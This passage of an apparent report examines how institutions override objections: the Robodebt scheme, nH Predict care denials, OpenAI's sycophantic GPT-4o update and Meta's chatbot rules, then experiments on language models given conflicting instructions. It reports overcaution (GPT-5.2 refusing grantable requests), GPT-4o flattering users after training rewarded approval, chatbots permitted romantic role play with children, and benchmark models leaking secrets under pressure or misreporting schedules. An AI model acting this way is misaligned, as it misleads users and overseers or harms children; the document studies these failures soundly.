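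On 23 December Scott Morrison became Minister for Social Services. He told an interviewer that he meant to be a "strong welfare cop on the beat" and asked the Department of Human Services for ways to protect the integrity of welfare spending. By mid-January the department had estimated in a draft reply that averaging would save A$1.2 billion, more than enough to pay for all its other proposals.

Social Services sent its written objections on 20 January 2015. The next day Ryman drafted a rebuttal arguing that averaging fitted existing debt policy, and asked two colleagues, "Hand on heart time – any exposure?" One replied that she did not think so.

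On 22 January officials from both departments discussed the proposal by telephone. Andrew Whitecross of Social Services said that averages could suggest a discrepancy but could not prove an overpayment in any particular fortnight, and that small discrepancies were not worth pursuing. By Whitecross's account, Withnell did not dispute this. Withnell replied that his department lacked the staff to collect better evidence and that leaving out the doubtful cases would mean losing the A$1.2 billion. The two departments' aims conflicted because every safeguard against false debts reduced the savings.

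Later that afternoon, a member of the compliance branch drafted a question to the department's lawyers about whether averaging was allowed. The lawyers had given advice a week earlier, but nobody had asked them about averaging. Ryman told her to wait, writing, "I think we are very safe based on the policy advice". Less than an hour later, Withnell sent his superior a new version of the proposal. He had deleted every mention of averaging and of the need for new legislation.

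### How the objection disappeared

Social Services noticed the deletions and restored the reference to the need for legislation. Its first draft said that neither policy nor law supported the proposal. Malisa Golightly, a deputy secretary at Human Services, asked why it could not simply say that the law would have to change, and the final wording was milder. The brief that Morrison signed on 20 February still said that legislation would be necessary.

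By 3 March the version for Cabinet stated that it would not be. It did not mention averaging, and it stated that the government would not change how it assessed income. It still provided for 866,857 reviews, and the expected savings had fallen only slightly, to A$1.1 billion. A Cabinet committee approved it on 25 March, as one of 51 social services proposals. In the May budget, the government expected the wider package to save A$1.7 billion over five years, mostly from this measure.

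The two inquiries disagree about how this happened. The National Anti-Corruption Commission found that Withnell had told Social Services officials that the new system would not use averaging, although he knew and intended that it would. It judged this corrupt conduct, but found too little admissible evidence for a prosecution. It accepted that Serena Wilson, a deputy secretary at Social Services, had believed such assurances. The royal commission had thought it "not credible" that anyone closely involved could have believed averaging was gone, when the number of reviews had not changed and the savings had barely changed.

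They also differ over the people at the top. According to InQueensland's *Gross betrayal dishonesty and collusion ministers ignored or dismissed robodebt concerns* (2023), the royal commission concluded that Kathryn Campbell, the head of Human Services, knew the Cabinet proposal was misleading and kept quiet because she knew Morrison wanted the plan and the savings depended on averaging. The National Anti-Corruption Commission cleared Campbell and Morrison of corruption, which is a narrower charge than bad administration. It accepted Morrison's evidence that he never asked officials to avoid legislation, and the officials it questioned supported his account. It blamed the compliance branch's ignorance of the law, an unrealistic timetable, and pressure from Golightly to deliver the savings.

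Both inquiries had the same emails, which show fairly clearly who objected and who removed the objection, but leave some doubt about what each person believed. Officials who already know how much money the government hopes to save may bend a rule without a minister having to ask.

### Warnings after the launch

In pilots during 2015, only about 40 percent of the people contacted got in touch, so Human Services had reason to expect averaging to decide most cases. It launched the full online system in September 2016 and was soon sending 20,000 notices a week. Staff left the compliance division's phone number off the letters because the savings depended on people going online. By 27 January 2017, the system had used averaging to raise debts against 99,404 people, 76 percent of those it had dealt with.

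Some staff had been uneasy from the start. Macdonald (2023) reports in *Frank and fearless advice in the robodebt royal commission final report* that Tenille Collins, an assistant director, was concerned in 2014 that nobody had tested the proposal with policy staff, lawyers or outsiders. Ryman shared her concern but felt short of time. Collins was the colleague who told him in January 2015 that she saw no exposure, so the emails alone would make her look more comfortable with the plan than she was. In 2017 Colleen Taylor, who worked at the government's benefits service, warned inside the department that "we should not be the ones stealing from our customers". The scheme had been running for months by the time she gave this warning, and changing it would have meant admitting that thousands of debts were doubtful. The Department of Social Services' *Robodebt saga shows need for frank and fearless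 public service*, an article by a minister in a later government, praises her for speaking up.

The Commonwealth Ombudsman, an official who investigates complaints about government, opened an inquiry in January 2017. Social Services obtained a new opinion from one of its own lawyers, who thought averaging was acceptable "as a last resort" but cited no law or case that allowed it. The department gave the Ombudsman this opinion and held back the advice from 2014. When the Ombudsman pressed for earlier advice, officials produced it and said that Human Services had since changed the process to deal with the problem, which was untrue. The National Anti-Corruption Commission found that Wilson intentionally misled the Ombudsman. In an April 2017 report, the Ombudsman accepted that the system raised accurate debts from the information available, and ministers then cited that report against their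 critics.

Social Services had gone from opposing averaging to defending it. By 2017 it shared responsibility for the scheme, and admitting that its first advice had been right would have exposed its failure to act on that advice.

Other warnings came from outside the two departments. InDaily's *Tax office raised robodebt data concerns* (2022) describes the first warning in the table, and the royal commission's overview, in the Tasmanian Times, covers the rest.

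| When | Who objected | Objection | Response |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2017 | A director at the tax office | Human Services should stop using tax data until it gave assurances about how it used them | Human Services insisted on continuing |
| Over the life of the scheme | Members of the tribunal that hears benefit appeals | Averaging alone could not prove a debt | Human Services corrected the individual cases and kept averaging |
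| August 2018 | Clayton Utz, a law firm | The law did not permit averaging of this kind | Social Services left the advice in draft |
| March 2019 | Government solicitors | Averaging could not establish the debt of a woman who was suing | Human Services reduced her debt to nil, but sought a further opinion |
| September 2019 | The Solicitor-General, a senior government lawyer | Averages could not prove a debt without other evidence | The government stopped relying on averages alone in November |

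Human Services could ignore the tribunal partly because the tribunal did not publish its first-level decisions, so one person's successful appeal did not help the next person in the same position. The woman's lawsuit also nearly ended without helping others. A second lawsuit led the government to accept a court declaration that averages were not enough.

The government repaid A$746 million to about 381,000 people and cancelled debts of A$1.751 billion. People had also received demands for debts they could not understand, some first heard of the debts from debt collectors, and journalists reported a young man's suicide. Human Services also failed to get what it wanted, because it had overestimated the debts and had to take on many temporary staff to handle enquiries. In 2017, ministers defended the scheme as recovering taxpayers' money. The Australian Government's *Government Response*, which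 a new government issued after the inquiry, quotes with approval the commission's description of the scheme as a "crude and cruel mechanism".

The Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme (2023) made 57 recommendations. It said departments should consult frontline staff when they design programs, and publish the rules and algorithms behind automated decisions so that independent experts can check them. It also said proposals to Cabinet should include any legal advice on whether they need new legislation. The National Anti-Corruption Commission reports that the government had carried out the recommendations on budget proposals by February 2026.

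Under the rule on legal advice, ministers would probably have seen the 2014 opinion. But officials could have left it out by saying it concerned an earlier version of the proposal, which was much the same excuse Social Services later gave the Ombudsman. A reviewer would also need to check whether the proposal had really changed, and the unchanged number of reviews would have been a good sign that it hadn't.

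### Staff who had to match the forecast

The American dispute over nH Predict concerns a forecasting tool that may have become harmful only when its forecasts were used as targets for staff. The tool estimates how long patients need care in a nursing facility or at home after they leave hospital. UnitedHealth Group, which owns the country's largest provider of Medicare Advantage plans (privately run health insurance, mainly for older people), acquired the tool's creator, naviHealth, in 2020. A lawsuit against UnitedHealth, as summarised in The Hospitalist, alleges that the tool compares a patient's diagnosis, age and living situation with a database of six million patients, then produces an expected length of stay and a target discharge date.

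In 2023 the health news site STAT published an investigation based on the company's internal documents. According to Kelly's *Suit Accuses UnitedHealth of Using AI to Wrongfully Deny MA Care*, the documents showed that naviHealth pressured employees to keep nursing-facility stays to targets derived from the algorithm, and that those who missed the targets faced discipline. A *Complaint* (2023) against Humana, another insurer that used the tool, puts the target at within 1 percent of the predicted number of days, which is less than five hours for a 20-day stay. The complaint takes this figure from STAT's reporting on UnitedHealth, so it is not independent evidence that Humana did the same.

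If the reports are right, managers set the goal the tool served in practice through the measures they used to judge staff, without needing to change the model. Under a target for a whole caseload, an employee could still extend one patient's stay by shortening another's, but would have little room if a group of patients all needed longer than the forecast. The target could also make the model look more accurate than it was, since a stay that ends because the insurer stops paying on the predicted day will match the prediction.

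The families of two deceased patients sued UnitedHealth in November 2023. They allege that the insurer overrode doctors' recommendations and cut off care that patients still needed, leaving them to pay for it themselves or go without. The treating doctors could object without risking a job at naviHealth, but they did not control payment. Employees who agreed with a doctor had more influence over payment but, according to STAT, could be disciplined for using it.

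UnitedHealth denies using nH Predict to decide coverage. It told Healthcare Dive that such decisions follow the government's criteria and the terms of each plan, and it told STAT that the tool is "used as a guide". Even if that describes the written policy, staff may have little choice in practice, because an employee who is allowed to depart from a guide may still expect a reprimand for doing so. Some Allegheny supervisors felt much the same about overrides.

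The plaintiffs also claim, according to HealthExec, that federal administrative law judges reverse about 90 percent of the denials that reach them. But they say that only about 0.2 percent of policyholders appeal. If the insurer denied care to 100,000 people, about 200 would appeal, and judges would reverse at most 180 of the denials. People with strong cases are probably more likely to appeal, so the reversal rate is weak evidence about the other 99,800. But with so few appeals, an insurer could make many mistakes without hearing about most of them.

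A federal judge let part of the lawsuit against UnitedHealth Group go ahead and later refused to narrow the search for evidence, according to Becker's *Judge denies UnitedHealth's bid to limit discovery in AI coverage denial case*. In February 2026 the company opposed a further demand for documents in its *Defendants' Memorandum in Opposition to Plaintiffs' Motion to Compel Discovery Responses*. On 9 March the judge ordered it to hand over internal records on whether it had designed the technology to override doctors' clinical judgment, according to Law360's *Estate of Gene B. Lokken, The et al v. UnitedHealth Group, Inc*.

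The order covers records that could show what the people who built and managed the system intended, a kind of evidence that the audit of the hospital cost-prediction score lacked. It does not decide whether the allegation is true, and the records could also help UnitedHealth, for instance if they showed managers approving longer stays whenever a clinician asked.

### A chatbot update that users liked

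In April 2025 OpenAI updated GPT-4o, the language model behind its chatbot ChatGPT, and the new version flattered people, encouraged their anger and endorsed impulsive plans. Researchers call such behaviour sycophancy. Within days, OpenAI published *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), which describes how the company trained, tested and withdrew the update.

During one stage of training, the model writes answers, several reward signals score them, and the training procedure makes high-scoring answers more likely. The signals measure qualities such as correctness, safety and helpfulness, and developers set the weight of each. For this update, OpenAI added a signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. It believes that this and other changes together weakened the main signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

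Some invented numbers show how this can happen. Suppose a frank answer scores 7 on the main signal and 4 on user ratings, while a flattering one scores 5 and 9. If the main signal has 80 percent of the weight, the frank answer scores higher overall, by 6.4 to 5.8. If that weight falls to 60 percent, the flattering answer scores higher, by 6.6 to 5.8. Developers can therefore favour flattery without deciding to, by giving more weight to a signal that happens to reward it.

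Before the launch, OpenAI's automated tests of the new version generally looked good, and a trial with a small number of users suggested that they liked it. But the company also asks experienced staff to talk to each model and judge how it behaves, and some of them said that this one "felt" slightly off. They were more worried about its tone and style, and did not explicitly report sycophancy. OpenAI had no launch test for sycophancy, even though staff had discussed the risk for some time and the company's published model guidelines discourage it.

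OpenAI went with the favourable figures over the testers' impressions. It began releasing the update on Thursday 24 April and finished the next day. By Sunday it could see that the model was misbehaving, and it changed the model's standing instructions that night. On Monday it began restoring the earlier version, which took about 24 hours. *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, the company's first explanation, reported that 500 million people used ChatGPT each week. OpenAI acknowledged that such behaviour could raise concerns about mental health and emotional dependence, but it did not estimate how many people the update had harmed.

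Willison (2025), a software developer who comments on AI, thought the biggest mistake was letting the results of tests and user trials outweigh the testers' concerns. That is a fair reading of the decision, but internal conflict probably explains only part of the failure. Even if everyone at OpenAI had agreed that flattery was bad, as its guidelines suggest they did, they would still have had no test for it, and the testers would still have had only a vague unease to report. The conflict was over whether to rely on the measured results or the testers' judgment. OpenAI's account uses "we" throughout and does not identify which team wanted to launch or who made the decision, so it cannot show whether commercial pressure played a part.

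The users' approval should have carried less weight. People rate an answer moments after reading it, and someone who has just been told that an impulsive plan is brilliant may well be pleased. The user trial and the new reward signal both relied on what users liked, so the trial was poorly suited to catching the fault the signal helped to cause.

OpenAI promised to treat behaviour problems, including deception and personality, as reasons to block a launch even when user trials look good. It also said it would add tests for sycophancy, give more weight to hands-on testing and, in some cases, let volunteers try a model before release. These rules would give the testers more power, but whether they can use it will only become clear when they object to a model that users like and the company is keen to release.

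### Rules that every department approved

In August 2025 Reuters reported on a leaked set of rules for Meta's chatbots on Facebook, Instagram and WhatsApp. The document, more than 200 pages long, set out what staff and contractors should treat as acceptable when building and training the chatbots. It covered what a chatbot could say, unlike the rankings some developers publish of whose instructions a model should follow. It allowed chatbots to flirt and engage in romantic role play with children.

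According to *Meta's AI rules have let bots hold sensual chats with kids*, a Reuters report carried by Dawn, the rules document stated that Meta's legal, public policy and engineering staff, including its chief ethicist, had approved it. The departments had therefore resolved any differences over the rules, at least on paper.

The rules barred chatbots from describing a child under 13 in terms that suggested the child was sexually desirable. But The Decoder's *Meta updates its AI chatbots to block conversations with teens* (2025) reports that they allowed a chatbot to call an eight-year-old's body a "treasure". The departments had evidently discussed the subject in some detail, so inattention alone cannot explain the result. They may have been looking for the most they could defend instead of asking whether a chatbot should come anywhere near that limit.

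Some departments may have approved the rules despite having reservations. *Meta backtracks on rules letting chatbots be creepy to kids* cites an earlier Reuters report that Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, had pushed for more engaging chatbots after cautious versions seemed "boring". The article infers that this pressure shaped the rules, and Meta did not comment on his role. If the inference is right, some staff may have signed off because they expected to lose the argument. Either way, a process requiring sign-off from several departments produced rules that Meta would not defend in public.

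Meta confirmed that the document was genuine and removed the passages on romantic role play with children after Reuters asked about them. It later changed its chatbots to avoid romantic conversations with teenagers and conversations about self-harm. In *Meta’s AI rules have let bots hold ‘sensual’ chats with kids* (2025), Evelyn Douek, a Stanford law professor, told Reuters that a platform that lets users post troubling material is in a different position from one that produces it. Meta's departments may have carried over habits from judging users' posts, which would help explain how they went wrong, but the leaked rules alone cannot confirm this.

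A company that wants to protect outsiders therefore needs more than agreement among its departments. It could let a child-safety group veto a rule, or publish its rules so that parents can object before its chatbots follow them. Here, a journalist's questions had much the same effect as publication, but only after the rules were in force.

### The disputes that leave no record

Social Services nearly dropped the Robodebt proposal before the scheme began. On 12 November 2014 an official there told colleagues that the department would now "take this off the table", and would tell Human Services once the final legal advice arrived. If the department had followed through, the objection would have succeeded, there would have been no royal commission, and nobody outside the two departments would have read the emails. Hospitals and companies may often drop bad proposals in the same way. Records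 mostly come out after a failure, so they can show how people overcame an objection but not how often objections fail.

Hindsight adds to the problem. An investigator who knows that averaging was unlawful will search the files for people who said so, and will find them. Most large projects probably attract warnings, many of them mistaken, and a manager reading them at the time cannot tell as easily which ones will matter. To judge how useful a lawyer's objection or a tester's unease is as a warning, researchers would also need the files of projects that went well.

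Even a powerful inquiry can establish only part of what happened. The Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme relied heavily on emails and briefs because it had little direct evidence, and much of the bargaining between the departments was done by telephone. An official at Social Services may have told Withnell about the legal doubts in a call on 12 January 2015, but the National Anti-Corruption Commission could only infer this from an email he sent to colleagues afterwards. The royal commission recommended standards for documenting important decisions and discussions. These would help later investigators, but officials who expect an inquiry may become more careful about what they write down.

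The four records also differ in who chose what became public. Australian officials had to hand over their emails and answer questions. STAT and Reuters chose which parts of the leaked documents to report, and the lawyers suing UnitedHealth chose the facts that best supported their clients. OpenAI wrote its own account, so its damaging admissions, such as overruling its testers, are more trustworthy than its omission of who made the decision. An auditor could collect a fairer sample by picking projects at random and reading their files, whether or not anything had gone wrong.

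## Experiments on language models given conflicting instructions

Leaked documents and inquiries show how people overcame objections, but only in cases that became public. With a language model, researchers can create the conflict themselves. They write instructions that no single reply can satisfy, send them to the model thousands of times and count how often it follows each one.

General-purpose models need such tests because, unlike a risk score, they can go into use while their standing instructions still contain unresolved disagreements between departments. Staff then add their own requests, often without being able to see the instructions those requests contradict. Any conversation can therefore raise the disagreement, and the model's reply will favour one party over another.

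Vendors also have an interest in how their models behave. One of the three goals that OpenAI (2025) lists for its models' behaviour is to protect the company from legal and reputational harm. A vendor's training affects every customer's system, as happened when an update to GPT-4o made it flatter users. Having both vendor and customers direct a model resembles common agency, in which several principals steer one agent, except that the vendor can publish rules on whose instructions come first.

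### The published rankings

Such a ranking is called a principal hierarchy. OpenAI describes its hierarchy in its Model Spec, a public document on how its models should behave. The hierarchy in the October 2025 version has five levels.

| Level | Who sets it | Who can override it |
|---|---|---|
| Root | OpenAI, in the Model Spec | Nobody |
| System | OpenAI, in the Model Spec or in messages it adds to a conversation | OpenAI |
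| Developer | The customer building a product on the model | OpenAI |
| User | The person using the product | OpenAI and the developer |
| Guideline | OpenAI, as default habits such as tone | Developers and users, even by implication |

OpenAI's *Model Release Notes* describe two later updates, in December 2025 and August 2026, and mention no change to this order.

The "developer" may be the hospital or county itself, or a software firm that sells to it. If it is a software firm, the ranking has no separate level for the county. OpenAI gives developers wide latitude because it trusts that those who restrict users too much will lose business in an open market. That competition gives little protection to county caseworkers, who have to use whatever the county bought.

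The levels don't distinguish between departments either. A message's rank depends on its place in the conversation, so every line in the developer's message has the same authority, whether the general counsel or an intern wrote it. Between instructions of equal rank, the later one takes precedence, which is an odd way to settle a dispute between legal and operations. One passage applies this rule to any later instruction, but a more detailed passage applies it only to instructions in a later message, so it is unclear what should happen when two lines of the same message conflict.

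Anthropic's constitution, which describes how its Claude models should behave, uses a similar order, with Anthropic first, then operators (the companies and individuals who build on the model), then users. In the version published in January 2026, the order is not strict. The model should trust an operator roughly as an employee trusts an employer, but operators may not turn it against the users it is serving. The constitution also lets an operator tell the model how much authority each user has, so that one person decides on a project's design and another on its resources. A hospital could use this to give nurses the final decision on urgency and finance staff the final decision on billing, but it would have to agree on that division first.

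According to OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026), staff from research, product, legal, policy and other functions comment on the Model Spec, and a broad group of them approves the final changes. OpenAI found that staff who disagreed could often reach agreement once they had written down the trade-offs precisely. A county that writes its assistant's instructions quickly has not had that discussion. OpenAI acknowledges that its models do not yet fully follow the Model Spec. Its published compliance test uses 596 prompts to cover 225 points in the text, an average of fewer than three per point.

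### Simulated colleagues with authority levels

In *Multi-User Large Language Model Agents*, Yang, Zhu and colleagues (2026) tested how well 26 models serve several people at once. They invented colleagues with job titles and authority levels, from 1 for an intern to 9 or 10 for a chief executive. In their formal model, the assistant maximises a weighted sum of the users' satisfaction within fixed limits on rank and access. The researchers supplied the weights, which Harsanyi's theorem does not specify and real departments argue about.

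Two sets of scenarios, each with 2 to 10 users, tested how models handle conflicting requests. In the first set of 304 scenarios, the model had to choose which requests to accept. For example, a chief executive wants to halt work on a new product and announce this to the company, while an engineer wants to continue and post updates on a personal blog. In the second set of 1,298, the model had to carry out the requests, which included requirements a computer could check, such as keeping a report under 100 words. The model's instructions for the second set were to satisfy everyone if possible and otherwise to put the higher authority first.

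The score for choosing which requests to accept falls when the model accepts a request it should have refused or refuses one it should have accepted. It is twice the number of valid requests accepted, divided by the number of requests accepted plus the number that were valid. If five requests are valid and the model accepts three of them plus one invalid request, it scores 6/9, or about 67 percent. The score for carrying out requests is mainly the share of the requirements met.

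Two further tests covered confidential information and scheduling. In the first, the model had to guard data such as a salary database, using a list of who could see it, while other users falsely claimed authority or pressed it to hurry. In the second, it had to find a meeting time that suited every required attendee. The table gives percentage results for six of the models.

| Model | Choosing requests | Carrying them out | Keeping secrets from unauthorised users | Answering authorised users | Arranging meetings |
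|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GLM-5.3 | 89.0 | 92.2 | 98.1 | 92.9 | 80.1 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 96.9 | 93.1 | 91.1 | 84.1 | 69.4 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 97.3 | 93.4 | 98.6 | 73.9 | 64.8 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 96.9 | 89.3 | 99.9 | 60.4 | 68.5 |
| GPT-5.2 | 57.1 | 82.5 | 100.0 | 61.2 | 59.7 |
| Llama 3 8B | 14.8 | 29.8 | 82.2 | 59.2 | 23.0 |

The best models were good at following a ranking they were given. GPT-5.2 did badly at choosing which requests to grant, accepting only 46 percent of those it could have granted together. In an office, an assistant like that would turn down requests from junior staff even when granting them would inconvenience nobody.

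Nearly all the models met fewer requirements when users disagreed. GPT-5.6 Sol fell from 94.2 to 86.8 percent, and the older Claude Haiku 4.5 from 86 to 62 percent. Yang and colleagues attribute the drop to conflict, but for at least GPT-5.2 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, the conflict scenarios probably just contained harder tasks. When they removed the conflict from these scenarios by giving four models only the top-ranked user's request, Qwen3-30B's score rose by 11 points and GPT-4o mini's by about 6, but GPT-5.2's barely changed and Claude Sonnet 4.5's fell by 7.

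In another check, the researchers gave the highest authority to the most junior job title and told the models that authority came from responsibility for the task. Three of the four models did about as well as before, but Claude Sonnet 4.5's score fell by 6.7 points, which suggests that it partly relied on assuming that senior people outrank junior ones. Such an assumption could cause trouble in a hospital where a nurse has the final say on when to call a doctor.

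The confidentiality test involved a trade-off between protecting secrets and helping authorised users, like the one between false alarms and missed cases. GPT-5.6 Sol almost never revealed a secret, but about 40 percent of the time it failed to give authorised users what they asked for. Claude Sonnet 5 was more helpful, but its privacy score fell from 99.7 percent in the first round to 91.1 percent in the tenth as users kept asking. An institution that picks one of these models also picks a balance between secrecy and helpfulness, perhaps without discussing it.

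Scheduling meetings was the hardest task. In one case, Llama 3 70B proposed Wednesday at 10:30 to a group. One member, Rupert, replied that he had critical system maintenance then and could only meet at 11:00 or 14:00. The model replied that it had found a time that worked for him too, and finalised 10:30. When the researchers let one organiser speak for everyone, with the same calendars, success rose by 15 to 32 points in the four models they tested. Much of the difficulty therefore came from keeping track of several people, which an assistant shared by several departments also has to do.

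The colleagues were simulated and their requests were artificial. Human raters judged most cases plausible in a sample of 60 about confidentiality and meetings, but nobody tested the models in a working office.

### Position, role and label

If a model follows a nurse's request over a hospital's policy, it may be responding mainly to how the two instructions are presented rather than to who wrote them. The policy comes first in the text, the software marks it as a system message (the channel for standing instructions), and it may carry a heading such as "Operator policy". In *Position, Role or Label*, Laddha, Pradhan and Srivastava (2026) varied the position, channel and heading while keeping the wording of the instructions the same.

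AI agents running on Claude Opus 5 wrote the 1,080 scenarios from a written guide, and the researchers reviewed every batch. Each scenario had up to five incompatible instructions. In one, an operator's policy, a configuration file, a user, a software tool's output and a note saved from an earlier session each specified a different capitalization style for a data file. The researchers ran 14 models that anyone can download, most of them both with and without step-by-step reasoning, and scored almost 1.9 million replies by computer. The table shows the range within each model family, as a percentage of the replies that followed one of the competing instructions.

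| How often | Qwen 3 | Qwen 3.5 | gpt-oss |
|---|---|---|---|
| An operator's instruction at the start beat a later one from another source | 6–17 | 12–42 | 63–76 |
| The later of two instructions from the user, tool or saved note won | 69–89 | 60–81 | 51–58 |
| The first of two instructions won when both were in the same user message | 72–90 | 80–95 | 75–76 |
| The second of two instructions won when both were in the system message | 24–36 | 11–23 | 29–33 |

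The Qwen 3 models mostly followed whichever message came last, even when it contradicted the operator's policy. OpenAI's gpt-oss models usually followed the policy, as OpenAI had trained them to do. However, there are only two gpt-oss models, and they differ from the Qwen models in other ways. The smaller one often did nothing, and when the researchers counted those replies, it followed the policy only 35 percent of the time.

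The last row is the most relevant to conflicts between departments. When two contradictory lines shared the system message, every model usually followed the first. If legal and operations both add a line to the standing instructions, whoever combines the text may therefore decide which department's line the model follows. The position of a whole policy can also matter. When the researchers placed the operator's policy after the competing instruction, gpt-oss followed the policy 12 to 20 points more often and Qwen 3 followed it 20 to 48 points more often.

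In tasks that involved calling a tool or writing a file, every model followed an opening policy less often when it was in the system message than when the same labelled text was in an ordinary user message. The cause may be the policy's position relative to the descriptions of the available tools, which the software also puts in the system message.

Explicit ranks helped models follow the higher-ranked instruction, especially with reasoning switched on. Among replies that followed one of the two instructions, the largest Qwen 3.5 model obeyed a numbered ranking 95 percent of the time with reasoning, up from 76 percent without it. But when the researchers also counted replies that followed neither instruction, no model reliably obeyed a ranking of even two levels.

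When the models followed one of two conflicting instructions, at most 2.92 percent of their replies mentioned the conflict or hedged. The researchers searched for set phrases, so they may have missed some warnings. A request for a formatted file also leaves less room for comment than a conversation does, and they tested no commercial models such as Claude or Gemini. Still, an institution should not count on its assistant to report that two departments have given it contradictory instructions.

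### Enforcing the ranking with ordinary software

If a model does not reliably respect rank, other software can help enforce it. *Harness-MU* (Fan, Nie and Dai, 2026) describes a system that controls a language model's inputs and outputs. The system first looks up what each user may see. A planning step then determines whose requests take priority and produces separate instructions for answering each user. The model writes each person's reply in a separate call that contains only that person's conversation, so one user cannot slip instructions into another user's conversation. Finally, ordinary code checks every reply and replaces any that would reveal a secret to the wrong person.

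The researchers tried it with four models on two parts of the benchmark by Yang and colleagues. The share of authorised users who got their information rose from 60 to 99 percent with DeepSeek V4 Pro and from 26 to 59 percent with GPT-4.1 nano, a much weaker model. When users' instructions conflicted, the share of the top-ranked users' requirements that were met rose from 87 to 97 percent with DeepSeek and from 31 to 78 percent with GPT-4.1 nano.

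No secrets leaked in any of these tests, but this is weaker evidence than it seems, because the final check and the benchmark both search replies for the same text of the listed secrets. A reply that paraphrased a secret could pass both. Before the final check, DeepSeek still leaked about 7 percent of the time, much as it did without the system. The separate calls therefore made the model more helpful, while the text search was mostly responsible for keeping secrets. An institution can still use such a search to protect the exact text of account numbers or passwords.

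Separate calls use more computing, though in one test the system took 11 percent less time because the calls ran in parallel. The larger limitation is that someone has to specify in advance who may see what and who outranks whom. Fan and colleagues acknowledge that their simulated users did not test ambiguous delegation or informal authority, which are both common in real offices.

### A benefits assistant with three instructions

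Suppose a county benefits office uses an assistant built on a language model. The legal department's instructions say the assistant must never estimate whether someone is eligible, and operations has added that it should close each case in one conversation. A caseworker then asks whether a mother of two who has just started a part-time job is likely to keep her benefits.

OpenAI's ranking places both departments' instructions above the caseworker's request, so the assistant should not give an estimate. The ranking does not determine what the assistant should do with the case.

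| What the assistant does | Legal's instruction | Operations' instruction | The caseworker |
|---|---|---|---|
| Declines and closes the case | Obeyed | Obeyed | Gets no answer and must reopen the case |
| Declines and leaves the case open | Obeyed | Broken | Gets no answer |
| Gives an estimate and closes the case | Broken | Obeyed | Gets an answer, which may be wrong |
| Explains the income rules, says it may not estimate, and refers the case to a supervisor | Obeyed | Broken | Gets some help and learns of the restriction |

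The first reply follows both departments' instructions exactly, so it would get a perfect score on a test that counted satisfied instructions, but it is probably the least useful to the family. The fourth reply is better in most circumstances, even though it breaks the operations department's rule, because it tells a person with some authority that the rules don't work for this case.

The answer might depend on the lawyers' purpose. If they were worried that claimants would treat an estimate as a promise, they may not have meant to restrict a trained caseworker who will check the result. They probably did mean to restrict the caseworker if their concern was that a claimant's lawyer could use a written estimate in an appeal. Under the Model Spec, models should consider the intent behind an instruction, but the assistant has only one sentence to infer it from, and the caseworker may not know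 that sentence exists.

The county could make the assistant more reliable by using something like Harness-MU. The assistant could give estimates to logged-in caseworkers and refuse them to the public, and the software would apply that rule whatever anyone typed. But the lawyers would have to agree to the rule first, and operations would have to accept that some cases will take more than one conversation.

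The assistant is unlikely to prompt that discussion if nobody arranges it. If it mentioned conflicts as rarely as the models that Laddha and colleagues tested, fewer than 30 of 1,000 replies to such requests would mention the contradiction. The rest would look like ordinary refusals or estimates, and a manager reading the logs would have little reason to think that the two departments disagreed.

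### When nobody has set the ranking

These experiments measure whether a model obeys a ranking. This is useful to know because an assistant that staff could talk out of a legal limit would be dangerous, and a predictable order lets people plan for how the assistant will behave. But the benchmark's right answer depends entirely on the numbers its designers chose. The assistant would be right to refuse if they gave the county's lawyers level 8 and the caseworker level 4, but right to estimate if they gave the caseworker level 9 because she is responsible for the case. Full marks in both cases would not show that the model can identify which arrangement serves the county better.

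Yang and colleagues similarly warn that their fixed hierarchy is not a recommendation. They want authority to come from explicit policies that others can check, and users to be able to contest an assistant's decision. They also note that ranking people by seniority can reinforce existing power imbalances. In Robodebt, an assistant that followed seniority would have sided with the managers who wanted the savings over the lawyers who doubted that the debts were legal.

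Authority in real institutions also tends to depend on the subject. A hospital's lawyers may have the final say on what it must record, and its nurses on which patient to see first. The confidentiality test comes closest to this, because each resource has its own list of authorised people, regardless of rank. But the lists are always complete, and nobody disputes them.

A test of how well a model handles unsettled authority would give it conflicting instructions without specifying which takes priority. It would score whether the model noticed the contradiction, asked who was responsible, and avoided irreversible actions in the meantime. An institution could run a simple version before launch by collecting the instructions each department wants to include, pairing those that might clash, and trying each pair in both orders. If the assistant's behaviour changed with the order, the departments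 would know that whoever edits the instruction file could be deciding which department's instruction the assistant follows.

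## Trials of ways to settle the conflict before training

Departments that find a contradiction in their instructions still have to resolve it, and with a predictive model they have to do so before training. Researchers and public bodies have tried several ways to do this. Some ask staff what a system should predict, or whether it should predict anything. Others turn people's preferences into votes, or test a system on real cases with an official ready to end the test. Few of these efforts changed a system in use, so there is more evidence about how people disagree over a design than about whether settling the disagreement produces a better design.

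### A goal other than finding a job

Denmark's labour-market agency introduced a model that predicts whether a newly unemployed person will stay out of work for a long time. It compares the person with others of similar age, education, income, ethnicity and medical history, and may then show the caseworker the words "increased risk of long-term unemployment". Naja Holten Møller, Irina Shklovski and Thomas Hildebrandt of the University of Copenhagen explored with caseworkers what other goals such software could serve. Their wider project also involved data scientists, software developers, ethnographers and two municipalities, according to the *Re-humanising automated decision making workshop report*.

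The study questioned the assumption that everyone who comes to a job centre is trying to get a job. In the University of Copenhagen's *Researchers take a stand on algorithm design for job centers*, Holten Møller says that a better goal for the most vulnerable people may be to clarify time frames quickly. Someone who is too ill to work, for instance, may mainly want to know when the job centre will decide what support they can have. A model built for that purpose might forecast how long the case will take and would not need to rate the person's chances of employment.

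The caseworkers also worried about how the score would affect their own judgment of vulnerable people. Holten Møller argued that they needed real influence over the target, and accepted that arranging this would be difficult and slow. But the agency had already introduced the score, and was still using it when Seidelin, Moreau and colleagues, in *Auditing Risk Prediction of Long-Term Unemployment*, examined it in dialogue with the agency. The caseworkers had come up with a different goal, but the agency did not have to adopt it or explain why it would not.

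*Street-Level Algorithms and AI in Bureaucratic Decision-Making* (Ammitzbøll Flügge, Hildebrandt and Møller, 2021) describes a separate workshop in autumn 2019, where about 35 caseworkers from various public services heard a short introduction to AI, then discussed when it could support or replace their decisions and when it should do neither. The researchers followed up with interviews at job centres. Caseworkers saw value in AI that would strengthen their position, either with managers when a client needed extra resources, or with clients when assigning them to a job placement programme.

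So the caseworkers did not object to software itself, but they wanted a tool they could use in arguments, including with their own managers, while the agency wanted early warning of long-term unemployment. The caseworkers' wishes may also have differed from their clients'. An unemployed person might not welcome a tool that makes an unsuitable programme harder to refuse, and no unemployed people took part in the workshop.

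### Questions to ask before a project starts

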